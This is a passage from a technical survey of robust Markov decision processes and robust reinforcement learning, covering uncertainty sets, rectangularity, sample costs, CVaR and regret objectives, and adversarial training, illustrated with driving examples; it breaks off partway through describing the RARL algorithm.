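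To solve the equation, a computer starts from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, then for any fixed $p$ the two averages also differ by at most $d$. Taking the minimum and the maximum cannot increase this difference, and discounting reduces the bound to $\lambda d$. With $\lambda=0.9$, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so every starting guess leads to the same solution. The resulting policy has one fixed action for each state, so it needs no memory or randomness.

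Iyengar's adversary may choose new transition probabilities each time the system returns to a state and base them on everything that has happened so far. Like the H-infinity bound, the guarantee therefore also covers a counterpart that learns, as long as its behaviour keeps the probabilities inside the set. The equation does not include the counterpart's goals, whereas a robust Markov game would treat it as a player with its own rewards.

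### Measuring the distance from the nominal model

The usual uncertainty set contains every distribution $p$ within some radius of the nominal distribution $q$. Suppose the nominal model gives probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to next states worth 10, 5 and 0, for an average of 8.0. Total variation measures how much probability must move to turn $q$ into $p$. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average falls to 7.0.

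Other distances lead to different worst cases. For each distance, the table gives the radius at which the worst case also lowers the average to 7.0. Probabilities are rounded.

| Distance | Formula | Radius | Worst probabilities of 10, 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac12\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 0.1 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
| Chi-square | $\sum(p-q)^2/q$ | 0.091 | 0.573, 0.255, 0.173 |
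| Kullback-Leibler | $\sum p\ln(p/q)$ | 0.040 | 0.579, 0.243, 0.179 |
| Wasserstein | Least total of probability moved times distance moved | 1 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 or 0.500, 0.400, 0.100 |

In the Wasserstein row, the distance between two states is the difference in their values. In practice the designer chooses the distance, such as the difference between two gaps in metres, so that a slightly shorter gap counts as a small error and an unexpected collision counts as a large one.

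The choice of set matters most for events that never occurred in the data. If $q$ gives a collision zero probability, so does every distribution in the table's chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets, however large the radius. The total variation set lets the adversary give the collision positive probability. So does a Kullback-Leibler set with $p$ and $q$ swapped in the formula, which Nilim and El Ghaoui build from the likelihood of the data in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter paper that preceded their journal article. A designer who expects other drivers to develop new habits needs a set that allows unseen outcomes.

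If the system is fixed, the designer can set the radius from data. For $n$ observations of one action in one state, Iyengar uses a standard approximation in which $2n$ times the Kullback-Leibler distance follows a chi-square distribution. With three possible next states and 95% confidence, the radius is about $3/n$, so the value of 0.040 in the table corresponds to roughly 75 observations. The 95% applies to each state and action separately, so in a model with 500 states and 10 actions, about 250 of the 5,000 true distributions would lie outside their sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use the observed history to build one region that has a chosen probability of containing all the unknown parameters at once. Neither calculation allows for a counterpart that changes after the designer has collected the data.

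Solving the robust equation takes more computing than solving the ordinary one, since each round includes a minimization for every state and action. For total variation and chi-square sets, most of this computation is sorting the next states by value. In Iyengar's tests on random problems with 500 states, both methods needed about 150 rounds, but the robust one took 8.8 seconds and the ordinary one 4.7. With 2,000 states, the robust method took 650 seconds and the ordinary one 136. Iyengar calls these results preliminary and notes that the code was not optimized. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives exact algorithms for sets based on total variation, with running times that grow only slightly faster than the problem size.

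Iyengar also compared the robust and ordinary policies on the task of deciding when to stop a random process and collect a payment. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The loss may have been small because the two policies differed in only a few states. Both figures come from a handful of randomly generated problems with at most 200 states, so they are weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a real application.

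### How small errors add up

A small radius can have a large effect when a task is long. Suppose a controller earns 1 point per step until a crash ends the run, and survives each step with probability 0.99. Its expected lifetime is $1/(1-0.99)=100$ steps. If a total-variation radius of 0.01 lets the adversary lower the survival probability to 0.98, the expected lifetime falls to 50 steps.

The same radius shortens the average lifetime of a more reliable controller by more. A controller that survives each step with probability 0.999 lasts 1,000 steps on average, and this radius reduces that to 91. The effect also depends on the length of a step. A car that decides ten times a second gives the adversary ten chances a second to cause a crash, so the designer should use a smaller radius than for a car that decides once a second.

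This loss would be real if the model were wrong. A single fixed system with a survival probability of 0.98 would also last 50 steps, so the adversary gains nothing here by changing its behaviour over time or between states. But a designer who picks 0.01 because it looks small may not realize that this protects against a doubling of the crash rate, or an elevenfold increase for the safer controller.

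### What rectangularity assumes about the counterpart

Rectangularity comes in two main forms. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but the uncertainty set may link the probabilities for different actions in that state, and the adversary must commit before seeing which action the controller takes.

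The appropriate form of rectangularity depends on when the neighbouring driver moves. If the neighbour sees the controlled car move and then responds, it can react differently to each action, so (s,a)-rectangularity fits. If both drivers move at once, the neighbour's move cannot depend on the controller's current action, so s-rectangularity fits better. Both forms let the neighbour behave as one kind of driver at a merge and as another at the next roundabout.

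Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that it matters whether the adversary sees the controller's action before setting the transition probabilities. Their example has two actions and two outcomes, worth 50 and 100 points. Action a leads to the worse outcome with some probability $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and action b leads to the better outcome with the same probability. An adversary that sees the action sets $x$ to 0.9 after a and to 0.1 after b, so either action yields an expected 55 points. If the adversary must set $x$ before seeing the action, the controller can toss a coin between a and b, which guarantees an expected 75 points for any $x$. The best policy for an s-rectangular set may therefore be random, while a fixed action is enough for an (s,a)-rectangular set.

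With convex sets, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under both forms of rectangularity, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is possible because the adversary can solve a small problem in each state without checking that the answers are consistent. Wiesemann and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard without rectangularity, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. According to Suilen and colleagues, even calculating the worst case of a single given policy is then NP-hard.

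Ou and Bi connect the hardness to a classic logic puzzle, in which the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false". In their construction, each clause becomes a state and the adversary sets the truth values. The task is hard because $x$ needs the same value in every clause. A rectangular adversary could make $x$ true in one clause and false in another, so each clause could be settled separately. This freedom makes rectangular problems easy, but it also lets the adversary combine behaviours that no single system would show.

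### A neighbour of one fixed but unknown type

Suppose the controlled car meets the same delivery van at a merge and then at a roundabout. The van's driver is one of two fixed types. One type gives way at the merge and blocks the car at the roundabout, and the other does the reverse. The car earns 10 points where the van gives way and 2 where the van blocks it.

| Counterpart | Merge | Roundabout | Total |
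|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Type B | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Rectangular adversary | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The car earns 12 points with either type, so the true worst total is 12. The robust Bellman equation gives 4, because it lets the adversary be type B at the merge and type A at the roundabout. The gap grows with the number of places. With ten places and ten types, each of which blocks the car at only one place, the true worst total is 92 and the rectangular total is 20.

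The lower figure is still a valid bound, since the car will earn at least 4 points, but it can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the car can avoid the van at either place by taking a detour worth 5 points. At each place, the robust controller compares the detour's 5 points with a worst case of 2, so it takes both detours and earns 10. Driving through both places would earn 12 with either type.

A controller with memory can do better still by driving through the merge and observing the van. If the van gives way, it must be type A, so the controller takes the detour at the roundabout and earns 15 points in total. If the van blocks the merge, it is type B and will give way at the roundabout, for a total of 12. This memory has no value under the robust Bellman equation, because a rectangular adversary's behaviour at the merge reveals nothing about its behaviour at the roundabout.

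Iyengar gives a purely statistical case of the same problem. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and first reveals only whether it is green. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 for any mix of blue and green. But a rectangular adversary can assume a different mix at each stage. It first assumes there are no blue balls, so the probability that the ball is not green is 1/3. If the ball is not green, the adversary then assumes there are 60 blue balls, so the probability that it is red is also 1/3. The bet seems to win with probability 1/9, although no possible urn gives that result.

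Iyengar also proves that a fixed adversary and a changing one give the same value when the controller's policy uses no memory, and concludes that the problems with rectangularity then disappear. This holds for an adversary that might change its behaviour between visits to the same state, but not for the van, because even Iyengar's fixed adversary can behave like type B at the merge and type A at the roundabout.

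Some uncertainty does vary from one state to the next. Iyengar suggests that rectangularity may suit road traffic better than data networks, because road delays can change before a vehicle returns to the same junction, whereas messages in a network return before conditions have had time to change. The rectangular adversary would be a reasonable model of a series of junctions with a different driver at each, but it is a poor model of a single neighbour with stable habits, or of a thousand cars that run the same software.

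### Keeping the states linked

If the designer can list a few possible types, they can use a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite set of complete models that differ only in their transition probabilities. One of these models is the true one, and it stays the same throughout. The worst case of a given policy is easy to calculate by evaluating the policy once in each model. Finding the best policy is harder because the policy needs memory and sometimes randomness. Suilen and colleagues describe how to treat the type as a hidden part of the state and apply methods for partially observed MDPs, which use the probability of each type given what has happened so far.

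They also report that, with two models, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a controller can reach a goal with certainty. With an arbitrary number of models, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP problem. The van has only two types, so its problem is easy, but 20 neighbours with two possible types each have about a million combinations.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) proposes a factor model for problems where many transitions depend on a few common causes, such as driver aggressiveness, which might affect behaviour at every junction. Each row of transition probabilities is a known mixture of a small number of uncertain distributions, called factors. The adversary chooses the factors rather than the transition probabilities at each junction separately, and the problem stays tractable if the factors can vary independently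 of one another. However, this requires that the reward not depend on the next state, and the model is then equivalent to a rectangular one. The factor model may still describe the designer's knowledge more naturally, but it does not remove the trade-off between linking states and keeping the problem tractable.

Another option is to enclose the linked set in a larger rectangular one and accept a pessimistic answer. Nilim and El Ghaoui do something similar with time. They derive their sets by assuming that the system never changes, then let the adversary change it at every step, because that problem is solvable. In discounted problems, the gap between the fixed and changing versions shrinks to zero as the time horizon grows. No such result holds for links between states, as the van example shows. Designers can also change the objective to a percentile or to regret.

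### How much data robust learning needs

So far the nominal model was given, but a learner has to estimate it from samples. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) show in the 2024 revision of *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that whether a stricter objective needs more samples depends on how the designer measures distance. They assume an (s,a)-rectangular set and a simulator of the nominal model that can produce samples from any state and action. The goal is a policy whose worst-case value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

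The table gives their results for $S$ states and $A$ actions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses $\lambda=0.99$, so the controller looks about 100 steps ahead.

| Objective | Samples needed | With $\lambda=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $SA/\left((1-\lambda)^3\varepsilon^2\right)$ | $10^6\,SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Robust, total variation, radius 0.1 | $SA/\left(0.1\,(1-\lambda)^2\varepsilon^2\right)$ | $10^5\,SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
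| Robust, chi-square, radius about 1 | $SA/\left((1-\lambda)^4\varepsilon^2\right)$ | $10^8\,SA/\varepsilon^2$ |

With the total variation set, robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and in this example it needs about a tenth as many. With the chi-square set it needs about 100 times as many, and for very large radii the number of samples needed grows without limit as the radius increases.

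The total-variation result makes sense because the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state at each step. It will probably have intervened before events far in the future happen, so those events matter little and the learner does not need to know them accurately. A larger radius lets the adversary move more probability, which reduces both the data needed and the guaranteed reward.

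Under a chi-square set, the worst case can depend on very rare events. If a crash has a nominal probability of 0.0001, a radius of 1 lets the adversary raise it to about 0.01, but a nominal probability of zero stays at zero. A learner that sees no crash in a few thousand samples will therefore miss a worst-case risk of about 1% per step, and it needs a lot of data to distinguish a nominal probability of 0.0001 from zero.

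These sample counts assume that the learner can start the simulator in any state any number of times, which is impossible for a car on a real road. The samples also come only from the nominal model, so they improve the estimate of the uncertainty set's centre but do not show how far another system's behaviour might depart from it. The designer still has to choose the set's radius.

### Robustness as a penalty

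The minimum in the robust Bellman equation often has a simple formula. For total variation it is the nominal average minus the radius times the difference between the highest and lowest values, as long as the highest-valued state has at least that much probability to give up. In the example above this is $8-0.1\times10=7$. For the chi-square set with radius $\rho$, Iyengar obtains

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_q[V]}$$

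when no probability falls to zero. The Kullback-Leibler set leads to the same kind of exponential average as the risk-averse version of LQG design. In each case the adversary has the effect of a penalty on uneven outcomes. Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty a regularizer, and many algorithms already include one to make training more stable.

Derman, Geist and Mannor develop this connection in work on twice regularized MDPs. Suppose first that only the rewards are uncertain. In some state the policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the true rewards differ from the nominal ones by a list of errors whose Euclidean length is at most $\alpha$. The worst errors lower the expected reward by exactly $\alpha\|\pi\|$. With two actions, a policy that always takes the same one loses $\alpha$ and a policy that tosses a coin loses $0.71\alpha$, so the penalty favours randomness.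 If the transition probabilities also have errors of length up to $\beta$, the full penalty is

$$\left(\alpha+\lambda\beta\|V\|\right)\|\pi\|$$

The first term regularizes the policy and the second also involves the value function, which is why the name includes "twice". The learner can subtract this penalty instead of solving a minimization at each step. But the formula allows errors that leave the probabilities no longer adding up to one. As a result, adding the same constant to every positive reward makes the best policy more random, even though no change that keeps the probabilities' sum at one has become more harmful.

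Eysenbach and Levine study maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common method that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is the entropy $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision among $n$ actions, the link to robustness is an identity:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_a\pi(a)\left(r(a)-\delta(a)\right)=\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)+H(\pi)-\ln n$$

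The adversary lowers the reward for action $a$ by $\delta(a)$, but the average of $e^{\delta(a)}$ over the $n$ actions must be at most 1. If it lowers some rewards, it has to raise others. The worst-case reward equals the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant, so the same policy is best for both.

The result for uncertain transitions is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy learning, with a suitably modified reward, maximizes a lower bound on a robust objective. The learned policy has some protection against changes in the dynamics, but the weight on the entropy bonus determines which changes, and these may have little to do with how other drivers behave. Randomness can also be dangerous, because a maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, including any that would cause a collision.

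Researchers also use regularizers against false observations, through which an adversary distorts the policy itself. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) bounds the reward lost to the worst permitted distortion. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the loss is at most $2/(1-\lambda)^2$ times the average total-variation distance between the action probabilities with true and with false observations. At $\lambda=0.99$ the multiplier is 20,000. No policy can lose more than 200 points in total, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below 0.01. Training penalizes a version of this distance, and this may well improve robustness even when the bound is too loose to use. The method raises the penalty's weight during training when estimated worst-case performance falls below a chosen level and lowers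 it otherwise.

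## Proofs and remedies concerning the cost of worst-case protection

The weight on a robustness penalty, the radius of an uncertainty set and the $\gamma$ of an H-infinity game determine how much ordinary performance the designer gives up for protection against the worst case. Control theorists have proved bounds on this loss for linear systems. For other systems, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the loss, either by weakening the adversary or by replacing the max-min objective.

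### What determines the extra cost

Lee and colleagues consider a linear system with two kinds of disturbance at once:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t$$

Here $w_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\delta_t$ is a disturbance that an adversary chooses. The adversary knows the noise up to the current step, and the disturbance's average energy per step cannot exceed $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the average-cost problem, and when there is no noise, it is the H-infinity problem. Between these cases, the best controller is the linear rule from the H-infinity game at some $\gamma$ above the limit $\gamma_\infty$. To find this $\gamma$, a computer guesses a value, calculates the average energy the adversary would use, and adjusts the guess until that energy equals $\varepsilon$.

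The budget gives $\gamma$ a concrete meaning. In the earlier one-state example with noise of variance 1, $\gamma=2$ is the right choice against an adversary with 0.76 times the energy of the noise. Its average cost per step is 6.16, compared with 6.49 for the average-optimal rule and 6.99 for the H-infinity-optimal rule, which assumes an adversary but no noise. If the noise is stronger and the budget stays the same, the best rule is closer to the average-optimal one.

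The next question is what the robust rule costs when there is no adversary. The extra cost grows with the square of the difference between the robust rule and the average-optimal rule, so a small step towards robustness is nearly free. For large $\gamma$ the difference shrinks roughly as $1/\gamma^2$, and the extra cost therefore shrinks as $1/\gamma^4$. In the one-state example it is 3.4% at $\gamma=2$ and 0.16% at $\gamma=4$. Lee and colleagues prove bounds of the form

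$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\;\le\;\text{extra cost}\;\le\;c_2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on other properties of the system. The number $\nu$ measures how far a given control effort can move the system in the direction where control is weakest. The number $\eta$ measures how much disturbances build up under the average-optimal rule in the most sensitive direction.

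A system that is easy to control in every direction has a large $\nu$, so the upper bound is low and robustness sacrifices little average performance. If the average-optimal loop strongly amplifies some disturbance, $\eta$ is large and, by the lower bound, the loss cannot be small. The upper bound holds only when $\gamma$ is well above $\gamma_\infty$, and the lower bound only when $\gamma$ is at least the worst-case gain of the average-optimal rule. The most cautious designs may therefore lose more average performance than these formulas suggest. The upper bound also contains high powers of several system properties, so it is more useful for identifying which systems lose more than for predicting the size of the loss.

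Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a position and a velocity. The controller pushes only the velocity, and the position changes by $\rho$ times the velocity at each step, so a small $\rho$ makes the position hard to control. For several values of $\rho$, they designed controllers for adversary budgets from 0 to 0.1 and plotted each controller's cost without an adversary against its cost under a budget of 0.1. As $\rho$ fell, both costs rose and the curves became wider, so the most robust controllers lost more ordinary performance. As $\rho$ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the average-optimal and robust controllers shrank steadily, but the costs eventually rose again because a large $\rho$ also amplifies disturbances.

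They also simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747. With purely random noise, the average-optimal controller did best and the robust one came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller beat the average-optimal and H-infinity-optimal ones, as well as a design that minimizes average cost under a cap on the worst-case gain. This test had no adversary, so some worst-case protection can help even against ordinary disturbances if they are correlated over time.

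### Choosing the size of the set

The simplest remedy is to shrink the uncertainty set, which restores ordinary performance but removes the guarantee for every model left out. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) warns that a small radius may protect too little and a large one may be too conservative. It chooses the radius by checking coverage on data not used to build the set.

Several recent works use conformal prediction to choose the radius, meaning the largest error to protect against. This statistical method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) applies it to robots that use a neural network to predict the results of their actions from camera images. Seo and Bajcsy set aside some recorded runs and note the largest prediction error in each. A radius that covers 99% of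 these errors, with a small correction for the number of runs, will also cover every step of a new run with a probability of at least 99%. The designer therefore chooses a failure rate, which is easier to interpret than a statistical distance.

This guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. A fixed machine can satisfy this condition, but drivers who are learning to exploit the controller do not, because their later runs differ systematically from their earlier ones. Seo and Bajcsy also exclude predicted states that look unlike the training data, since the adversary could otherwise exploit errors in the neural network. The same filter could exclude new driving habits if it were applied to a traffic model.

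*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a way to widen the set for moderate changes between calibration and use, but the designer must still choose how large a change to allow for, which was the original problem. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) is closer to the problem of adaptive counterparts, because customers' behaviour depends on the seller's price. The radius of its set has one part for statistical error and another that grows with the distance between the permitted decisions and those already tried. A carmaker could similarly collect data with several versions of a cruise controller and use a larger set for versions unlike any of them. This would require a limit on how sharply drivers' behaviour changes from one version to the next.

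A designer can also avoid choosing a radius. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the uncertainty set from mixtures of candidate models, so it is small when the candidates agree and grows as they diverge. The method provides no guarantee for behaviour outside these mixtures. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) lets the designer set either a coverage level or a target result. Given a target, the method measures how easily prediction errors would make a decision miss it.

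### Averaging over the bad cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. In the earlier example, the policy that follows closely earns 10 points with a gentle driver and 0 with the one driver in ten who brakes hard. Its worst 20% of drives average 5 points and its worst 50% average 8. The cautious policy always earns 7, so it has the higher CVaR if the chosen fraction is below one third. If hard braking happened once in a million drives, close following would have the higher CVaR at 5%, but the max-min objective would still select the cautious policy.

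CVaR no longer guarantees a minimum for the worst case, but it keeps some robustness to errors in the model. CVaR at 5% equals the lowest average reward when an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 20. The bound therefore still holds if the designer underestimates a danger by a factor of 20. As with chi-square sets, the adversary cannot raise the probability of an outcome whose nominal probability is zero. If a method applies CVaR separately at every step, the factors multiply, and even CVaR at 50% lets the adversary make a particular ten-step sequence 1,024 times as likely.

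Seo and Bajcsy compared CVaR with their calibrated worst case on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. Each method estimated which states were unsafe, meaning that the worst disturbance would make a collision unavoidable, and overrode the driver when necessary. The car travelled at 1 metre per second, and unseen pushes changed its velocity by up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction.

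| Method | Safe states judged unsafe | Unsafe states judged safe | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Worst of several samples | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Calibrated worst case | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Lowering the CVaR fraction reduced failures and increased false alarms, as expected. The calibrated worst-case method had fewer of both than CVaR at 5%, probably because it searches for bad outcomes directly, while CVaR finds them by sampling. In a second test, where the disturbance randomly reversed the steering, the calibrated method failed in 3.8% of runs and CVaR failed in about 6% at every fraction. Both tests used the same kinds of disturbance in training and evaluation, so they do not show how the methods would perform under new kinds.

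Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, train a controller against several learned adversaries and maximize its average reward against the worst $k$ of them. In their helicopter example, an adversary can set physically impossible parameters. A max-min controller would give up real-world performance to prepare for these, whereas averaging gives the other adversaries some weight. If a controller scores 2, 6, 7 and 9 points against four adversaries, its average against the worst two is 4, but the designer can promise no more than 2.

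This changes the objective when the adversaries are fixed. But Dong and colleagues let each adversary learn to minimize the reward, and nothing in their formula keeps the adversaries different. If all of them found the single worst strategy, the average over any $k$ would equal the worst case, and the objective would be max-min again. Any reduction in conservatism therefore depends on the adversaries failing to find that strategy or settling on different ones. Dong and colleagues do report more robust policies in simulation.

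### Limiting how fast the adversary can change

Rectangularity lets an adversary change a pendulum's mass and length completely from one step to the next. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) describes the system with a few parameters that apply in every state, and lets the adversary change them by at most $L$ per step. This restores performance that the controller would otherwise lose by preparing for impossible jumps, but the controller has no guarantee against a sudden change.

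If the controller can observe the parameters, they become part of the state, and repeatedly applying a modified Bellman equation converges to the true worst-case value. If it cannot, as is usually the case with other drivers' intentions, convergence is not guaranteed and a good policy may need memory. Zouitine and colleagues prove only that, in this second case, the worst-case value changes gradually over time.

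The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters that were scaled to run from 0 to 1. Scores in the table are scaled so that an ordinary learner gets 0 and M2TD3, an existing max-min method with no speed limit on its adversary, gets 1. Each entry is an average across the five robots. The slow adversary used $L=0.001$, so it needed at least 1,000 steps to move a parameter across its range.

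| Training method | Slow adversary | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with a speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| The same, parameters observed | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The speed limit greatly improved performance against slow changes and on average, and it did not appear to worsen the overall score for the worst fixed parameters. But on one robot, the four-legged Ant, the limited method scored −0.06 with the worst fixed parameters, while M2TD3 scored 1. Scores for the worst fixed parameters also varied a lot between training runs. The version with the convergence proof, which observed the parameters, did worse on this measure.

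A limit on how fast behaviour can change suits habits that shift over weeks, such as those of commuters getting used to automated cars. It would not suit a driver who gives way and then suddenly cuts in, unless the model included the driver's habits as slowly changing parameters and treated individual moves separately.

### Comparing the controller with the best alternative

A low reward can mean that the policy is poor or that no policy could have done well. The max-min objective does not distinguish between the two, so it can favour a policy that does slightly better in an environment where every policy does badly, even if it does poorly in environments where high reward is possible. Regret is the difference between the best reward possible in an environment and the policy's reward there. The minimax-regret policy is the one whose largest regret across environments is smallest. The table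 shows the returns of two policies in three environments.

| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Max-min picks A because its worst return, 4, is higher than B's. If these are the only two policies, A's largest regret is 6, in the first environment, and B's is 1, in the third, so minimax regret picks B. The designer gains 6 and 5 points in the first two environments and gives up one point of guaranteed return. Choosing B with probability 6/7 and A otherwise would lower the largest expected regret to 0.86, so the best policy may be random.

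Regret also depends on which alternatives exist. Suppose we add a third policy, C, that returns 0, 0 and 12. The best return in the third environment is now 12, and the largest regrets become 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C. Minimax regret switches from B to A although neither policy has changed, while max-min still selects A.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) breaks a policy's regret into the loss from each action compared with the best one. This gives a Bellman equation for regret that is exact when the uncertainty is rectangular. For linked uncertainty, the adversary chooses a complete model and holds it for $n$ steps. A larger $n$ prevents more of the impossible combinations but takes more computing. A percentile objective instead maximizes the reward that the policy reaches with a given probability.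 *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that this can be less pessimistic than max-min but gives no bound on performance.

*Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (Sabag, Lale and colleagues, 2021) compares a real controller with one that knows all future disturbances. It minimizes the largest difference in cost between them, called regret, per unit of disturbance energy. The resulting controller adds a correction based on past disturbances to the rule that is optimal on average. It still bounds the worst-case gain, because its cost under any disturbance is at most the cost of the controller that knows the future plus the regret, but this bound is weaker than the H-infinity one.

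They compared the designs on models of an aircraft, a helicopter and a chemical reactor. The next table gives average costs as multiples of the average-optimal controller's and squared worst-case gains as multiples of the H-infinity controller's.

| System | Average cost, regret-optimal | Average cost, H-infinity | Squared gain, regret-optimal | Squared gain, average-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
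| Aircraft | 1.17 | 88 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| Helicopter | 66 | 120 | 1.23 | 2.37 |
| Reactor | 12.9 | 16.8 | 1.22 | 3.35 |

Sabag and colleagues write that regret-optimal control generally comes close to the best on both measures. It does for the aircraft, but for the helicopter its average cost is 66 times the minimum. The H-infinity controllers are designed at the limit $\gamma_\infty$, and a slightly higher $\gamma$ might have given a much lower cost, so the table probably overstates how much moderate robustness raises the cost.

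*Safe Control with Minimal Regret* (2022) extends this approach with hard limits on states and actions. *Regret of $H_\infty$ Preview Controllers* (2026) gives the controller knowledge of the next few disturbances. In an example from the paper, regret falls rapidly as this preview lengthens. A neighbouring car that announced its planned braking could provide such a preview.

Sabag and colleagues compute regret by comparing a controller, on the same sequence of disturbances, with a clairvoyant one that knows them all in advance. This comparison is fair for wind, which does not react to the controller. But a driver who does react would have behaved differently beside the clairvoyant controller, so the regret does not measure what the designer lost by choosing this one.

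The controller can also switch policies while in use. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, study attacks on a controller's observations, where policies trained for the worst case lose performance when attacks are weak or absent. They prepare a small set of policies and choose among them at random before each run, favouring those that have earned more. If $N$ is the number of policies, $H$ the steps per run and $T$ the number of runs, and each step earns between 0 and 1, the average regret against the best policy in the set is at most

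$$2H\sqrt{\frac{N\ln N}{T}}$$

With five policies and 100 steps, the bound after 1,000 runs is 18 points out of a possible 100. Lowering it to 5 points takes about 13,000 runs. The guarantee covers only the average over many runs, so any single run may go badly. Liu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can efficiently achieve low regret in every case when the comparison includes all possible policies, so they keep the set of policies small.

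### When the price is worth paying

All these remedies weaken the guarantee in some case, and this matters most when the controller cannot recover from a failure. Suppose close following scores 10 points on a normal drive and loses a million points in a fatal crash, while the cautious policy scores 7 and never crashes. Close following has the higher average if the crash probability is below about three in a million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about a million test drives without a crash. A designer without that evidence cannot tell which policy has the better average, and giving up 3 points per drive may be reasonable.

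Rigter and colleagues make a related argument for medicine, and recommend minimax regret there. Regulators have to examine a treatment policy before anyone uses it, so a fixed policy with a known worst-case shortfall is more suitable than one that learns from its mistakes. If a bad outcome is death, however, a patient may care more about its probability than about how much better another policy would have done. That favours limiting the probability of death in the worst case.

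This defence of conservatism does not justify an arbitrarily large uncertainty set. If the set is so large that every action leads to a crash in the worst case, the max-min objective ranks all actions equally and provides no protection. Seo and Bajcsy describe a milder version of this problem, in which a car's steering may randomly reverse. Driving straight past the obstacle is safe whatever the steering does, but it looks dangerous if the adversary can choose motions that the car cannot make, so the controller may reject its safest option.

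Designers can also apply worst-case reasoning to safety alone. In Seo and Bajcsy's safety filter, an ordinary policy controls the robot, and a robust controller takes over only when the proposed action could lead to an unavoidable failure, so the robot loses performance mainly near dangerous states. In trials with a robot arm, the robust filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. A filter like this needs a clear definition of failure, which is easier to give for a collision than for a gradual loss, such as other drivers learning to take advantage of a car's caution.

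## Analyses of whether training against an adversary converges

The max-min guarantees apply only to a policy that solves its max-min problem. When a system is nonlinear and has too many states to list, designers usually search for that policy by training two neural networks against each other. This training may converge to a worse policy or not converge.

### The RARL algorithm

Much of the later work builds on RARL, a method that Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. Like Morimoto and Doya, they treat errors in a simulator, such as too little friction, as extra forces. The adversary is a second learned policy that pushes on chosen parts of a simulated robot, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. At each step, both policies observe the state and act at the same time. The controller receives a reward $r$ and the adversary $-r$.

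Training alternates between the two:

1. Give both policies random starting parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run the robot several times with both policies acting, and use the recorded states, actions and rewards to improve the controller. Do this for a set number of updates.
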